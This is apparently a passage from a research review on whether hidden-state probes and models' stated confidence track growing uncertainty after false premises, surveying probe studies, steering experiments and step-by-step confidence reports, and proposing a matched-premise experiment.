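| Premises called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Premises called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Calling the premises incorrect reduced the difference between right and wrong answers from 0.54 to 0.18. So a false statement earlier in the text can change how the hidden states represent a later statement, even when measured by a probe trained without premises.

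Scores nearer 0.5 don't reliably indicate greater uncertainty. An average of 0.59 could come from moderate scores on every question or from a mixture of very high and very low ones. The scale is also somewhat arbitrary, because Schouten and colleagues rescaled the probes to make them comparable.

A more serious problem is that irrelevant text also changed the scores. Random characters in place of the premises changed this probe's score 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it 0.90 times as much. For a probe trained on texts with premises, the figures were 0.52 and 0.58, which are lower but still large. A probe's score may therefore change after a false premise partly because text was added, whether or not the premise is false.

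Schouten and colleagues also changed the hidden states directly. In Llama-2-13B, they moved the representation of a premise described as correct towards "false" along the probe's direction, without changing the text. This lowered the probability for answers that followed from the premise and raised it for answers that contradicted it, by about ten percentage points at most. The representation of a premise therefore seems to have some causal effect on the representation of what follows, but most of the original score remained.

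Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model as an assistant, makes it more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the scores were more sensitive to the words "correct" and "incorrect" in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. If they are right, a chat model might accept a false premise more readily than a base model, but this experiment didn't continue the text far enough to show it.

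### When the context changes the direction itself

Using a fixed probe means assuming that the difference between true and false lies along the same direction before and after the premise. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. They subtracted the hidden state before the false completion from the one before the true completion, then measured the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it.

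The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers and became more similar in the middle layers, but never fully aligned. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. For contradictory passages, the angle grew again in the later layers of three of the four models.

If context turns the direction that separates true from false states by an angle θ, a fixed probe captures only cos θ of the distance between those states. At 60 degrees, it would lose half of that distance even if the model separated true from false as well as before. Context also tended to increase the distance, which would offset some of the loss.

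A fall in a fixed probe's score after a false premise could mean that the hidden states now encode the information along a different direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends scoring one fixed direction in every condition and reporting the results alongside those of probes refitted to each condition. If the refitted probe works well where the fixed one fails, the information is still present in another form.

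The angles in Adarsh and colleagues' experiment may make the problem look larger than it is. The hidden states came from a model about to follow an instruction to support or refute a statement, so the vectors probably also encode the instruction. The angle could be smaller for a probe trained on statements that the model only reads.

### False premises in real questions

Wagner also tested the models on CREPE, a set of questions that people had asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Annotators marked about a quarter of these questions as resting on a false presupposition. Wagner took 500 of these and 500 sound questions, and measured how well each signal separated them:

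| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
| --- | --- |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.49–0.58 |
| The model's reply when asked whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-of-means probe on hidden states | 0.74–0.78 |

The models' answers to questions with false premises had about the same average token probability as their answers to sound questions. The hidden states still contained a moderate signal of the false premise. The probes were probably detecting more than vocabulary, since the words alone reached only 0.59. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain information about a false premise that the model's confidence doesn't reflect.

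The signal is far weaker than the near-perfect results on SelfAware suggest. The sound questions were also different questions, not corrected versions of the false-premise ones, so the probe could be picking up other features of questions written by people with mistaken ideas, such as unusual combinations of subjects.

Confidence can sometimes reveal a problem with the question. Wagner also asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary questions about real countries and countries with invented names, and confidence distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.90. The model has nothing to recall about an invented name, but it has plenty to recall about both the Eiffel Tower and Rome, which may be why a question that places the tower in Rome is harder to detect as false from the output.

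### Errors that look like recall

Probes also have trouble with familiar subjects. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave two models incomplete factual sentences, such as one about the city where Barack Obama was born. The wrong answer "Chicago" draws on a strong association, since Obama and Chicago often appear together in training data. For an obscure person, the model may produce a city with little connection to the name.

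To distinguish these two kinds of error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated with the subject. They then trained classifiers to tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3-8B:

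| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge about the subject, regardless of whether the answer is true. Their method partly accounts for the similarity between errors and correct answers, since it selects errors that depend on the subject about as strongly as correct answers do. But they found the same similarity when they altered the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, tests they hadn't used to sort the errors. An AUROC of 0.69 is also above the chance level of 0.5, so the hidden states may carry some information about truth.

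Their sentences contained no false premises, but the result suggests how a probe might respond to one. If the text places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model can produce "Tiber" by recalling an ordinary fact about Rome. A probe that mostly detects missing knowledge would then show no unusual uncertainty. A premise about an invented tower in an invented city might produce a strong signal of uncertainty simply because the names are unfamiliar. A study of false premises should therefore report results for familiar and unfamiliar subjects separately.

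### From a readable signal to an effect on the answer

Information that a probe can read may have little influence on what the model writes. In a 2026 test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SelfAware, a probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 97.4%. But the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones, so whether it abstained had almost no relation to answerability. On average, the probe's scores were slightly further towards the unanswerable side for the unanswerable questions the model answered than for those it declined.

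This gap is probably smaller than it looks. Word choice alone explains much of the probe's success on SelfAware, and some of the unanswerable questions are hypothetical or matters of opinion, so a thoughtful discussion can be a good response to them. The researchers used a small language model to classify which replies were abstentions and checked only 15 of its classifications by hand.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, argue that such gaps are the main cause of hallucination. On their account, models detect uncertain questions, but the signal lies mostly in directions that barely affect the next token. They compared hidden states for 500 factual questions and 2,000 impossible ones, some of which had false presuppositions. The states for impossible questions varied in more directions locally, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 in the three language models for which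 they tabulate it. (Their abstract claims a factor of two to three, which only their image generator reached.)

The evidence is mixed on whether the difference between factual and impossible questions reaches the output. In Qwen-2.5-7B, average confidence was 0.251 on factual questions and 0.268 on impossible ones, which fits the paper's account that it does not. In Llama-3.1-8B, average confidence was 0.047 on factual questions and 0.022 on impossible ones, which suggests that it does. Small changes to the hidden state along the direction from factual to uncertain questions affected the predictions no more than small changes in random directions, but large changes along it had a stronger effect than large random ones.

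In their most striking result, the researchers raised the refusal rate of two models from 0% to nearly 100% by training a probe to recognise uncertain inputs and using its output to increase the score of an "unsure" token. This usefully shows that a probe can trigger a refusal, but the researchers added the connection between the two. They ran the test on questions chosen to cause hallucinations, so a probe that marked every question as uncertain would have done equally well. Both were base models, which have had no training in refusing questions, so a starting rate of 0% isn't surprising.

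Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a much closer connection in two chat models. They told the models to answer questions from a passage, or to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. At many layers and positions, they subtracted the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They kept the difference that most increased the probability of "unanswerable" when added to the hidden states. Adding this direction at sufficient strength made the models abstain in 96% of cases.

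That figure is weak evidence of the signal's ordinary influence, since the researchers chose the direction for its effect and could make it as strong as they liked. But when they removed the direction, the models tended to answer even when the passage was insufficient, so the signal must have contributed to abstention at its normal strength. The contrast with Ruscio and Thompson's base models suggests that the link between the signal and abstention depends on training and on whether the prompt includes abstention as an option.

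A signal may also control only the beginning of a reply. Kazei pushed the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal just before the first token, and could make every reply open like a refusal. Only about a third became real refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing the hidden states produced real refusals just as often. So even a strong internal signal at the first token might have little influence several sentences later.

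*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (2026) divided hidden states into simpler features and suppressed them one group at a time. Suppressing features related only to uncertainty lowered accuracy, while suppressing those related only to wrong answers usually changed almost nothing. A feature can therefore predict errors without causing them. The drop in accuracy also suggests that at least some internal uncertainty is connected to the output.

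Wagner tested whether an outside program could use the signal. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B never explicitly challenged a false premise in 120 CREPE questions. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Wagner then used a probe to choose which questions got this instruction. The model challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones, compared with 26% and 20% when the same share of questions got the instruction at random. With equal numbers of false and sound premises, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision, which doesn't match these rates. The hidden states therefore contained useful information that the model hadn't used when told to check the premise.

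### More than one kind of uncertainty

A probe trained to predict correctness may not measure uncertainty in general. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) used 16 sets of questions on subjects such as general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. For each set, they trained a linear probe to predict whether a model's answer would be right. Most of the probes did better than chance on new questions from the same set, but many were close to chance on other sets. The probes' directions were also nearly at right angles to each other. Mathematics was a partial exception, since probes trained on one set of word problems often worked on the others.

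Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty. The probes' poor transfer supports this conclusion, but the angles between them are weaker evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to a right angle, so noise in training can make two probes look unrelated. Directions that differ greatly can also have similar effects. Kazei used different methods to find three refusal directions in Qwen3-1.7B, which were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing the hidden states along any of them turned most wrong answers into refusal openings.

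So in the Roman tower example, a flat reading from one probe wouldn't rule out growing uncertainty. A probe trained on trivia might stay flat while a different direction in the hidden state tracked a growing conflict between the story and real geography. Researchers could reduce the risk of missing this by following several probes, including one trained on false-premise texts.

### What one reading can show

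Most of these experiments measure the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the model's own answer can't influence the result. With a matched true premise and a suitable baseline, this measurement could show that a false premise changes the hidden state, and by how much at that point. It could also show that the model has information about the premise that its confidence doesn't reflect, as the CREPE results suggest.

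But a reading at the end of the prompt can't show whether uncertainty accumulates over the continuation, because it is taken before the continuation begins. Schouten and colleagues go further by scoring a statement that follows the premises, but they measure only one such statement in each text. A single later reading wouldn't be enough either, because accumulation, a constant offset and absorption can all produce the same gap at any one point.

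## Hidden-state probes followed through a continuation

No published study appears to have followed a probe for truth or uncertainty through matched continuations of true and false premises. Ravfogel and colleagues matched all-true with all-false contexts but took only one reading from each. Most researchers who follow a probe along a text instead compare right and wrong solutions to problems. Their work still shows how probe readings change over a text and how they can be misleading.

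### A wrong value carried through a calculation

The study by Goel and colleagues comes closest to the matched design. They generated 500 problems of two to four steps, each with a clean version and one to three versions containing a wrong value at some step. They recalculated every later step from the wrong value, so the text consistently builds on the error, as a story about the Roman tower builds on its location.

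They had predicted that a probe signal lasting over several steps would be a better sign of a wrong final answer than a high peak. The results refuted this, since persistence did not separate right from wrong answers. The test relates the signal only to the final answer, so it doesn't show whether the signal grows or fades with distance from the error.

Goel and colleagues also plot the signal against token position, but each point averages the hidden states of all tokens up to that position. Suppose a probe's score is 0 until a false word at token 100 and 1 from then on. The running average would be 0.50 at token 200 and 0.75 at token 400, so a constant offset would look like accumulation.

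It is also not certain what this probe detects. Its AUROC had already risen from 0.50 to about 0.9 after one layer. One layer is probably too little computation to check a multiplication, so part of the signal may come from visible oddities such as a wrong unit or an extra digit. Goel and colleagues report that the probe still worked when they trained it on four types of error and tested it on a fifth, which makes this less of a worry. Even so, a wrong value stays in the prefix for the rest of the text, so a probe could keep detecting it after the model had stopped being uncertain.

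### Hard problems that look like failing solutions

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. This seems to suggest the model's uncertainty about its success is present almost from the start and can't build up much afterward.

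However, half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. These rates imply that a predictor using only which half a problem came from would reach an AUROC of 0.77. The probe still reached 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone, but difficulty also varies within each half.

AUROC is also the wrong quantity for tracking uncertainty. If the probe's confidence fell by the same amount in every solution, the ranking of the solutions would not change, so neither would the AUROC. David trained a separate probe for each prefix length, so scores at different lengths aren't on a common scale. David attributes the decline in AUROC late in the reasoning to easier problems dropping out as their solutions ended. Only 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached 512 tokens.

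Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a simple example of how difficulty can mislead. A coding agent attempted two tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the attempt, has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts. Within either task it is exactly at chance, because all ten attempts get the same score. In general,

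AUROC_pooled = w · AUROC_within + (1 − w) · AUROC_cross,

where w is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. In the example, 18 of the 100 pairs are of this kind, so the pooled value is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. In the researchers' own datasets, w was below 0.001, so pooled AUROC reflected almost nothing about individual attempts. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* takes this further: the 2026 paper of that name points out that w is zero when a study records one attempt per problem, as David's did. Even a very high AUROC could then come from difficulty alone.

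Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then trained probes on the hidden states of two open models that had attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times each. They took readings after one, three, five and ten turns. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the data rule out values above roughly 0.55, so any early signal is weak. With other coding agents, predictors based on visible behaviour improved from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten on the same set of runs, so signs of failure may take time to appear.

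Studies of reasoning also found that much of the signal came from the question. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), correctness was much harder to predict when comparing solutions to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that features of the question predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did, although some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question.

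Matched premises remove most, but not all, of this confound. A model may have learned less about the Tiber than about the Seine, so a probe could register a harder topic in the Roman version. Swapping the cities between two landmarks would balance this difference as well as word frequency.

### A gap that grew in one model and not in another

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) plots a probe's error score at each step of right and wrong solutions to math problems. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap in score between wrong and right solutions was largest, 0.41, at the first step. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.38.

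Accumulation would produce a growing gap like the one in the larger model, but so could other things. The researchers trained the probe on the last token of complete solutions, so the gap could widen because the probe works better on later hidden states, which look more like its training data. It could also widen because new errors appear as wrong solutions go on. The probe was also fairly weak in this model, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.953 in the smaller one.

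To control for difficulty, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and looked at the problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't:

| Model | Problems with both outcomes | Error score, right solutions | Error score, wrong solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.278 | 0.481 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.154 | 0.391 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.454 | 0.502 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.363 | 0.561 |

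Three of the four models show a gap of about 0.2, so the probe seems to detect something about the solution as well as the problem. The samples are small, though, and the paper's text gives standardised differences of 0.55 to 0.83 while its table gives 0.13 to 0.69. In a reasoning model with only 14 such problems, the difference went the other way and was not significant. The comparison also gives only one score per solution, so it can't show whether the gap in Qwen2.5-7B would still grow from step to step if every right solution were paired with a wrong one to the same problem.

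### One word that settles the answer

Correctness is only an indirect label for uncertainty. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured the spread of possible answers directly. They sampled alternative continuations at each token of a solution by Llama-3.2 3B and recorded how often each final answer came up.

In one problem, the correct answer was that a book sold at a 3% profit. The model wrote "loss" at the 114th token, and the distribution of answers shifted abruptly from 3% profit to 3% loss. The researchers could often steer the model to the right answer by adding a vector to its hidden states before that word, but almost never after it.

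The word works as a false premise that the model wrote itself, and most of its effect on the answer came at once. Uncertainty did not build up gradually, because the model was already heading toward a definite wrong answer. But this is a single example, and the researchers chose problems on which the model was undecided, so such sudden shifts were likely.

They also used ten problems to train a linear probe that predicts the distribution of answers from the hidden state at each token. They scored its predictions by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and higher for worse ones. The probe scored 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a probe on the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B, a different model reading the same text, and 0.85 for always guessing the most common answer. So the text contained most of the information, and the model's own hidden states added a little more.

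The test may be too easy, because the researchers held out individual tokens rather than whole problems. A held-out token could have a neighbour in the training set with almost the same distribution of answers. Still, this kind of label can change from token to token, so it suits research on false premises better than final correctness does.

### After the step that ruins a solution

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, located the step at which a wrong solution becomes unrecoverable. They gave hard mathematics problems to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and resampled continuations from many points in each solution. They defined the failing step as the first one from which the share of successful continuations stays at or below 10% for the rest of the solution.

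If uncertainty jumped at the failing step, or began to build up there, a probe should be able to locate it. The researchers trained one for this purpose on the smaller model. They compared it with a rule that ignores the hidden states and always picks a step at the same fraction of the solution's length. This rule does quite well because failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through in the smaller model. (Most of the errors that Zhu and colleagues studied began in the first 30% of the working, so models can probably recover from many early errors.)

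On 2,289 held-out solutions, the probe did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. The hidden states may still contain the information. The labels are noisy because the researchers identified each failing step from only a few samples per position, and averaging five probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings.

Another of their probes predicted whether the final answer would be right. In the larger model, the probe's predicted correctness was lower at the failing step than at steps in similar positions. In the smaller model they detected no difference, but they had only about a tenth as many solutions to compare.

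By the end of the solution, this drop had mostly disappeared. In the larger model, the probe still gave 81% of the solutions ruined by one step at least a 50% chance of being right, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that had stayed recoverable throughout. After the researchers adjusted for length, difficulty and two other variables, a difference of 12.5 percentage points remained. This probe's confidence scores therefore seem to be higher when a model has committed to a wrong path than when it could still have gone either way, as absorption predicts.

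The result depends on the probe, though. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, labeling each wrong solution with the share of its continuations that succeeded. In the larger model, the correctness probe scored a ruined solution above a recoverable one 76% of the time, compared with 40% for the other probe. The probes differed in several ways, so the labels may not fully explain the gap. Still, the hidden states can retain some sign that a solution has gone wrong even when a standard correctness probe indicates confidence.

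### Smoothing and drift

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, computed probe scores at every token of the reasoning of seven models, mainly to predict whether the final response would be harmful. Scores based on single tokens changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers therefore gave the probe the highest value each feature had reached so far (the cumulative maximum). For harmful responses, taking the maximum over the text raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.925.

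Using each feature's cumulative maximum helps a monitor catch any sign of danger, but it would spoil a test for absorption. If a feature rises from 1 to 5 at "Rome" and falls back to 1 in the next sentence, its cumulative maximum stays at 5 until the end. The probe's score can still fall for other reasons, but a brief reaction to the premise would tend to look permanent.

Single-token readings may be good enough for comparing groups of texts. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the probe on the models' own reasoning, these readings reached an average AUROC of about 0.86. Averaging over many pairs also reduces the noise. If single readings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the average gap over 500 independent pairs has a standard error of about 0.016. Averaging the tokens within each sentence would reduce the noise further without including readings from earlier sentences.

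The probes' weak signal may be a bigger problem than the noise. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), linear probes detected hallucinated tokens with an AUROC of only 0.543 to 0.574, compared with 0.770 to 0.833 for a method that used no hidden states. We could infer very little about the model from a flat curve produced by such a weak probe.

Probe scores can also drift with position. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked probe scores for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity through ten-turn conversations with eight models. The wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations between the first and tenth turns, but by only 0.17 between the second and tenth. If a study's baseline reading came before the first reply, this early shift could be mistaken for an effect of the premise.

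Subtracting a true-premise control removes any drift that both versions share, but it doesn't correct for a probe's loss of sensitivity. In the same study, the distance between conversations with high and low instructed interest averaged 3.2 standard deviations at the first turn and 2.4 afterwards. If an uncertainty probe lost sensitivity to the same degree, a constant gap of 0.40 would appear to shrink to 0.30, and the experimenter would report absorption. Interest is very different from uncertainty, so we don't know how large this effect would be for an uncertainty probe.

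### An experiment that could answer the question

An experimenter could start with about 500 pairs of true and false premises, matched for length and plausibility and placed in the same speaker's turn. The experimenter would follow each premise with a fixed ten-sentence text that fits either premise and, in separate runs, with the model's own continuations. If the gap between probe readings for true and false premises grew only in the model's own text, the material it added would be the likely cause.

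All texts should have the same number of sentences, so that every point on the curve covers the same set of texts, which wasn't the case in David's test. Some models will correct the false premise instead of building on it, and those continuations need a separate analysis. In the fixed texts, the experimenter should vary the order of elaborations and new claims, because otherwise a difference between the two could come from their positions in the text.

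The experimenter would train the probe on unrelated texts, at many positions and not just at the end, and then freeze it. The spread of possible answers, as Zur and colleagues measured it, would be a suitable label. Training the probe to predict whether the model's answers are correct is riskier. In *Not One Belief*, the output of a frozen probe on Qwen2.5-7B tracked the answer the model kept after the user's next message. After the Roman premise, such a probe might show growing confidence only because the model was sticking with Rome. A separate probe for truth could show whether the hidden states still represented the claim about Rome as false.

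To check that the frozen probe stays sensitive throughout the text, the experimenter could insert sentences that the model is known to be uncertain about, some early and some late. The probe should respond equally strongly to both. If it doesn't, the experimenter should also report results from a refitted probe.

Two baselines would guard against meaningless curves. The first is to train the same kind of probe many times on randomly shuffled labels, which shows how large a slope can arise by chance. The second is a predictor that uses only the position in the text. Results from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show why the second is needed. Across tasks, a predictor using three measures of length beat their best hidden-state probe by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC, although the length predictor was at chance within tasks. With fixed texts of equal length, the position-only predictor gives a gap of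 exactly zero. The gap may not be zero in the model's own continuations, because the sentences differ in length.

For pair i and sentence t after the premise, the gap can be written as

G_i(t) = a_i + b_i(t − 1) + noise,

where a_i is the gap in the first sentence and b_i is the slope. The main test is whether the average slope over all pairs differs from zero. To calculate its margin of error, the experimenter should resample whole pairs, because sentences from one text aren't independent.

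A few hundred pairs might well be enough. If the noise in each sentence's gap had a standard deviation of 0.3 and were independent from sentence to sentence, the average slope over 500 pairs of ten-sentence texts would have a standard error of about 0.0015. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.004 per sentence, which adds up to less than 0.04 over the whole text. Real texts would need more pairs, because neighbouring sentences share much of their noise and the slope will vary between premises.

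Finding no significant slope wouldn't establish a constant offset, because the experiment might be too small to detect a slope. The experimenter should decide beforehand how small a slope counts as negligible, and claim a constant offset only if the whole confidence interval falls within that range. Comparing the early and late sentences separately would also help. Grünefeld and colleagues found that uncertainty fell less linearly in correct solutions than in wrong ones, and a straight line can miss a gap that rises and then falls.

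| Pattern | Gap in the first sentence | Average slope | Finding that would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accumulation | Zero or positive | Positive | Probes with shuffled labels give equally steep slopes |
| Constant offset | Positive | Negligible | Surprising true premises produce the same gap |
| Absorption | Positive | Negative | The probe reacts less to uncertain sentences late in the text |
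| No signal | Near zero | Negligible | The probe also misses the inserted uncertain sentences |

The experimenter should calculate the slope separately for elaborations and new claims, since theory predicts that the two slopes may differ. If the gap shrank by 0.05 per sentence on elaborations and grew by 0.05 per sentence on new false claims, the pooled slope for a text with equal numbers of both would be zero, and the gap would appear constant even though it changed on both kinds of sentence.

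## Confidence that models state step by step

Stated confidence is easier to track through a text than hidden states, because anyone who can prompt a model can ask it for a confidence score after every step. Theron did this in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a single-author preprint on four open models solving mathematics problems. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14.7B).

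### Two figures and the rule that links them

After each step, the model wrote two percentages. One was its confidence that the step, taken on its own, was correct. The other, labelled "On-track", was its confidence that all the steps so far were correct. The on-track figure should fall as a solution gets longer, because every step is another chance to go wrong.

Let c_i be the chance that step i is right, given that all the steps before it are right. By the chain rule of probability, the chance that the first k steps are all right is

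g_k = c_1 × c_2 × … × c_k.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes the same rule as a test of whether a model's confidence in a question with several parts agrees with its confidence in each part. For a solution with four steps, the rule might give:

| Step | Confidence in the step | On-track confidence under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 95.0% |
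| 2 | 98% | 93.1% |
| 3 | 90% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 95% | 79.6% |

The four models didn't behave like this. At the first error in a solution, their average on-track figure was within half a point of their average step figure. It exceeded the product of the step figures by 9.2 points in Qwen and by 0.6 to 1.7 points in the others. The other models gave most steps a figure close to 100%, so they had very little doubt to combine. For example, five steps at 99.9% have a product of 99.5%. Their smaller excess therefore doesn't mean that they combined their doubts any better.

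Theron concludes that the models treat the on-track figure as a repetition of the step figure. That is probably right, but the prompt leaves some doubt. If a model takes "on its own" to mean the overall chance that a step is right, whatever came before, the on-track figure can be as high as the lowest step figure. In the example, that would allow 90% after step 4, which would be reasonable if all the doubts had the same source, such as an ambiguous word in the problem.

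Because the product also falls in solutions without errors, a falling on-track figure wouldn't by itself show accumulation.

### What the models wrote at their first error

Theron sampled eight solutions to each problem and kept the problems that a model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as a judge, looked for the first wrong step in each solution. It found 2,017 usable solutions with an error.

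| | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-track figure at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track figure in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Errors at which it fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Matched sound steps at which it fell as much | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| AUROC of the on-track figure, within position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
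| AUROC of the step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |

For the AUROC values, Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track. Later steps are therefore more likely to be off track, so a detector that uses only the step number does fairly well. The within-position figure removes this advantage by comparing only steps with the same number. On that measure, the models' stated confidence was almost useless for detecting off-track steps.

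The figures also changed very little after the error. In Llama, the average on-track figure was 97.9% one step before the error and 97.2% both at the error and one step after it. This resembles a very small constant offset, although the averages cover only one step after the error. In the other three models, the three averages differed by at most 0.3 points.

Theron suspected that models might express doubt at an error and then quickly become confident again, which would be a form of absorption. The test measured how much of each drop in stated confidence the model recovered at the next step. It used 117 drops of at least 10 points, 53 of them at errors and the rest in error-free solutions. Models recovered no faster after errors. However, 88 of the 117 drops came from Llama, and the other models expressed doubt too rarely for a useful test.

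### Writing doubt into the text

Theron then cut solutions off just after the wrong step and wrote in the two confidence figures. In one condition both were 95%, and in another both were 10%. The model continued from there. A third condition kept the model's own figures and added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. Theron also wrote 95% or 10% after sound steps in error-free solutions. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

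| Where the text was cut, and what Theron added | Qwen | Llama | Mistral | Phi-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After an error, 95% | 21.2% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| After an error, 10% | 27.5% | 20.8% | 8.4% | 24.5% |
| After an error, a sentence pointing it out | 37.0% | 35.2% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| After a sound step, 95% | 92.6% | 81.8% | 69.7% | 93.8% |
| After a sound step, 10% | 89.1% | 68.8% | 62.1% | 75.7% |

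Writing a confidence of 10% instead of 95% raised the correction rate by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain, in Phi-4, comes from 25 cut-off solutions, compared with 80 for each of the other models. Since the two conditions differed only in the numbers, the stated confidence must influence what the model writes next.

But the low figure also led models to backtrack from sound reasoning. A second version of the test included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the on-track figure was below 50%. Llama then showed signs of backtracking in 92.3% of continuations from errors and 91.7% of continuations from sound steps. For Phi-4, both rates were 83.5%. So the models seem to have treated the low figure mainly as an instruction to reconsider, making little use of any knowledge they had of whether the step was wrong.

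Theron argues that models fail to correct themselves mainly because they don't detect their errors. The results support this only in part, because even when the added sentence named the faulty step, no model reached the right answer in more than 43% of continuations. *Contextual Drag* (2026) also found that on the Game of 24, a number puzzle, a wrong draft generally still affected a model's reasoning after the model had explicitly identified the draft as wrong.

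### How accurate an alarm has to be

Suppose a separate detector raises an alarm at suspicious steps, and a program writes 10% there. This helps when the step is wrong and does harm when it is sound. Let π be the detector's precision, meaning the share of its alarms that are at real errors. Let G be the gain in accuracy from writing 10% after an error, and L the loss from writing it after a sound step. The average effect of an alarm is

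πG − (1 − π)L.

This is zero when πG = (1 − π)L, so the break-even precision is

π* = L / (G + L).

Without the instruction to re-examine, G for Llama is 20.8 − 10.6 = 10.2 points and L is 81.8 − 68.8 = 13.0 points, so the break-even precision is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. It is 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. With the instruction, it falls to 28% for Qwen and 21% for Phi-4 but rises to 59% for Llama and 81% for Mistral.

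These thresholds are probably somewhat too low for practical use. Both G and L compare an inserted 10% with an inserted 95%, but a real system would replace the model's own figures. Llama corrected 13.4% of errors when its own figures stayed in place, so replacing them with 10% gained only 7.4 points. Theron didn't run the own-figures condition on sound steps. If the loss there were still 13.0 points, the break-even precision would be 64%.

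Precision also depends on how common errors are. For example, a detector might flag 60% of wrong steps and 5% of sound ones. If one step in ten is wrong, 57% of its alarms are correct, just above Theron's threshold for Llama. If one step in twenty is wrong, only 39% are correct, and acting on the alarms would make Llama less accurate.

Some systems can do much better. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents working in a computer terminal checked their finished solutions. When a check indicated an error, it was right 92.65% of the time on average, which is above all of Theron's thresholds, but the checks caught only 61.43% of wrong solutions. Checking a complete solution may also be much easier than judging one step in the middle of a calculation.

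### What the figures imply about internal uncertainty

Theron didn't measure token probabilities or hidden states, so the results don't rule out internal uncertainty in the models. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that a stated confidence figure may reflect training patterns, the wording of the prompt or the fluency of the preceding reasoning.

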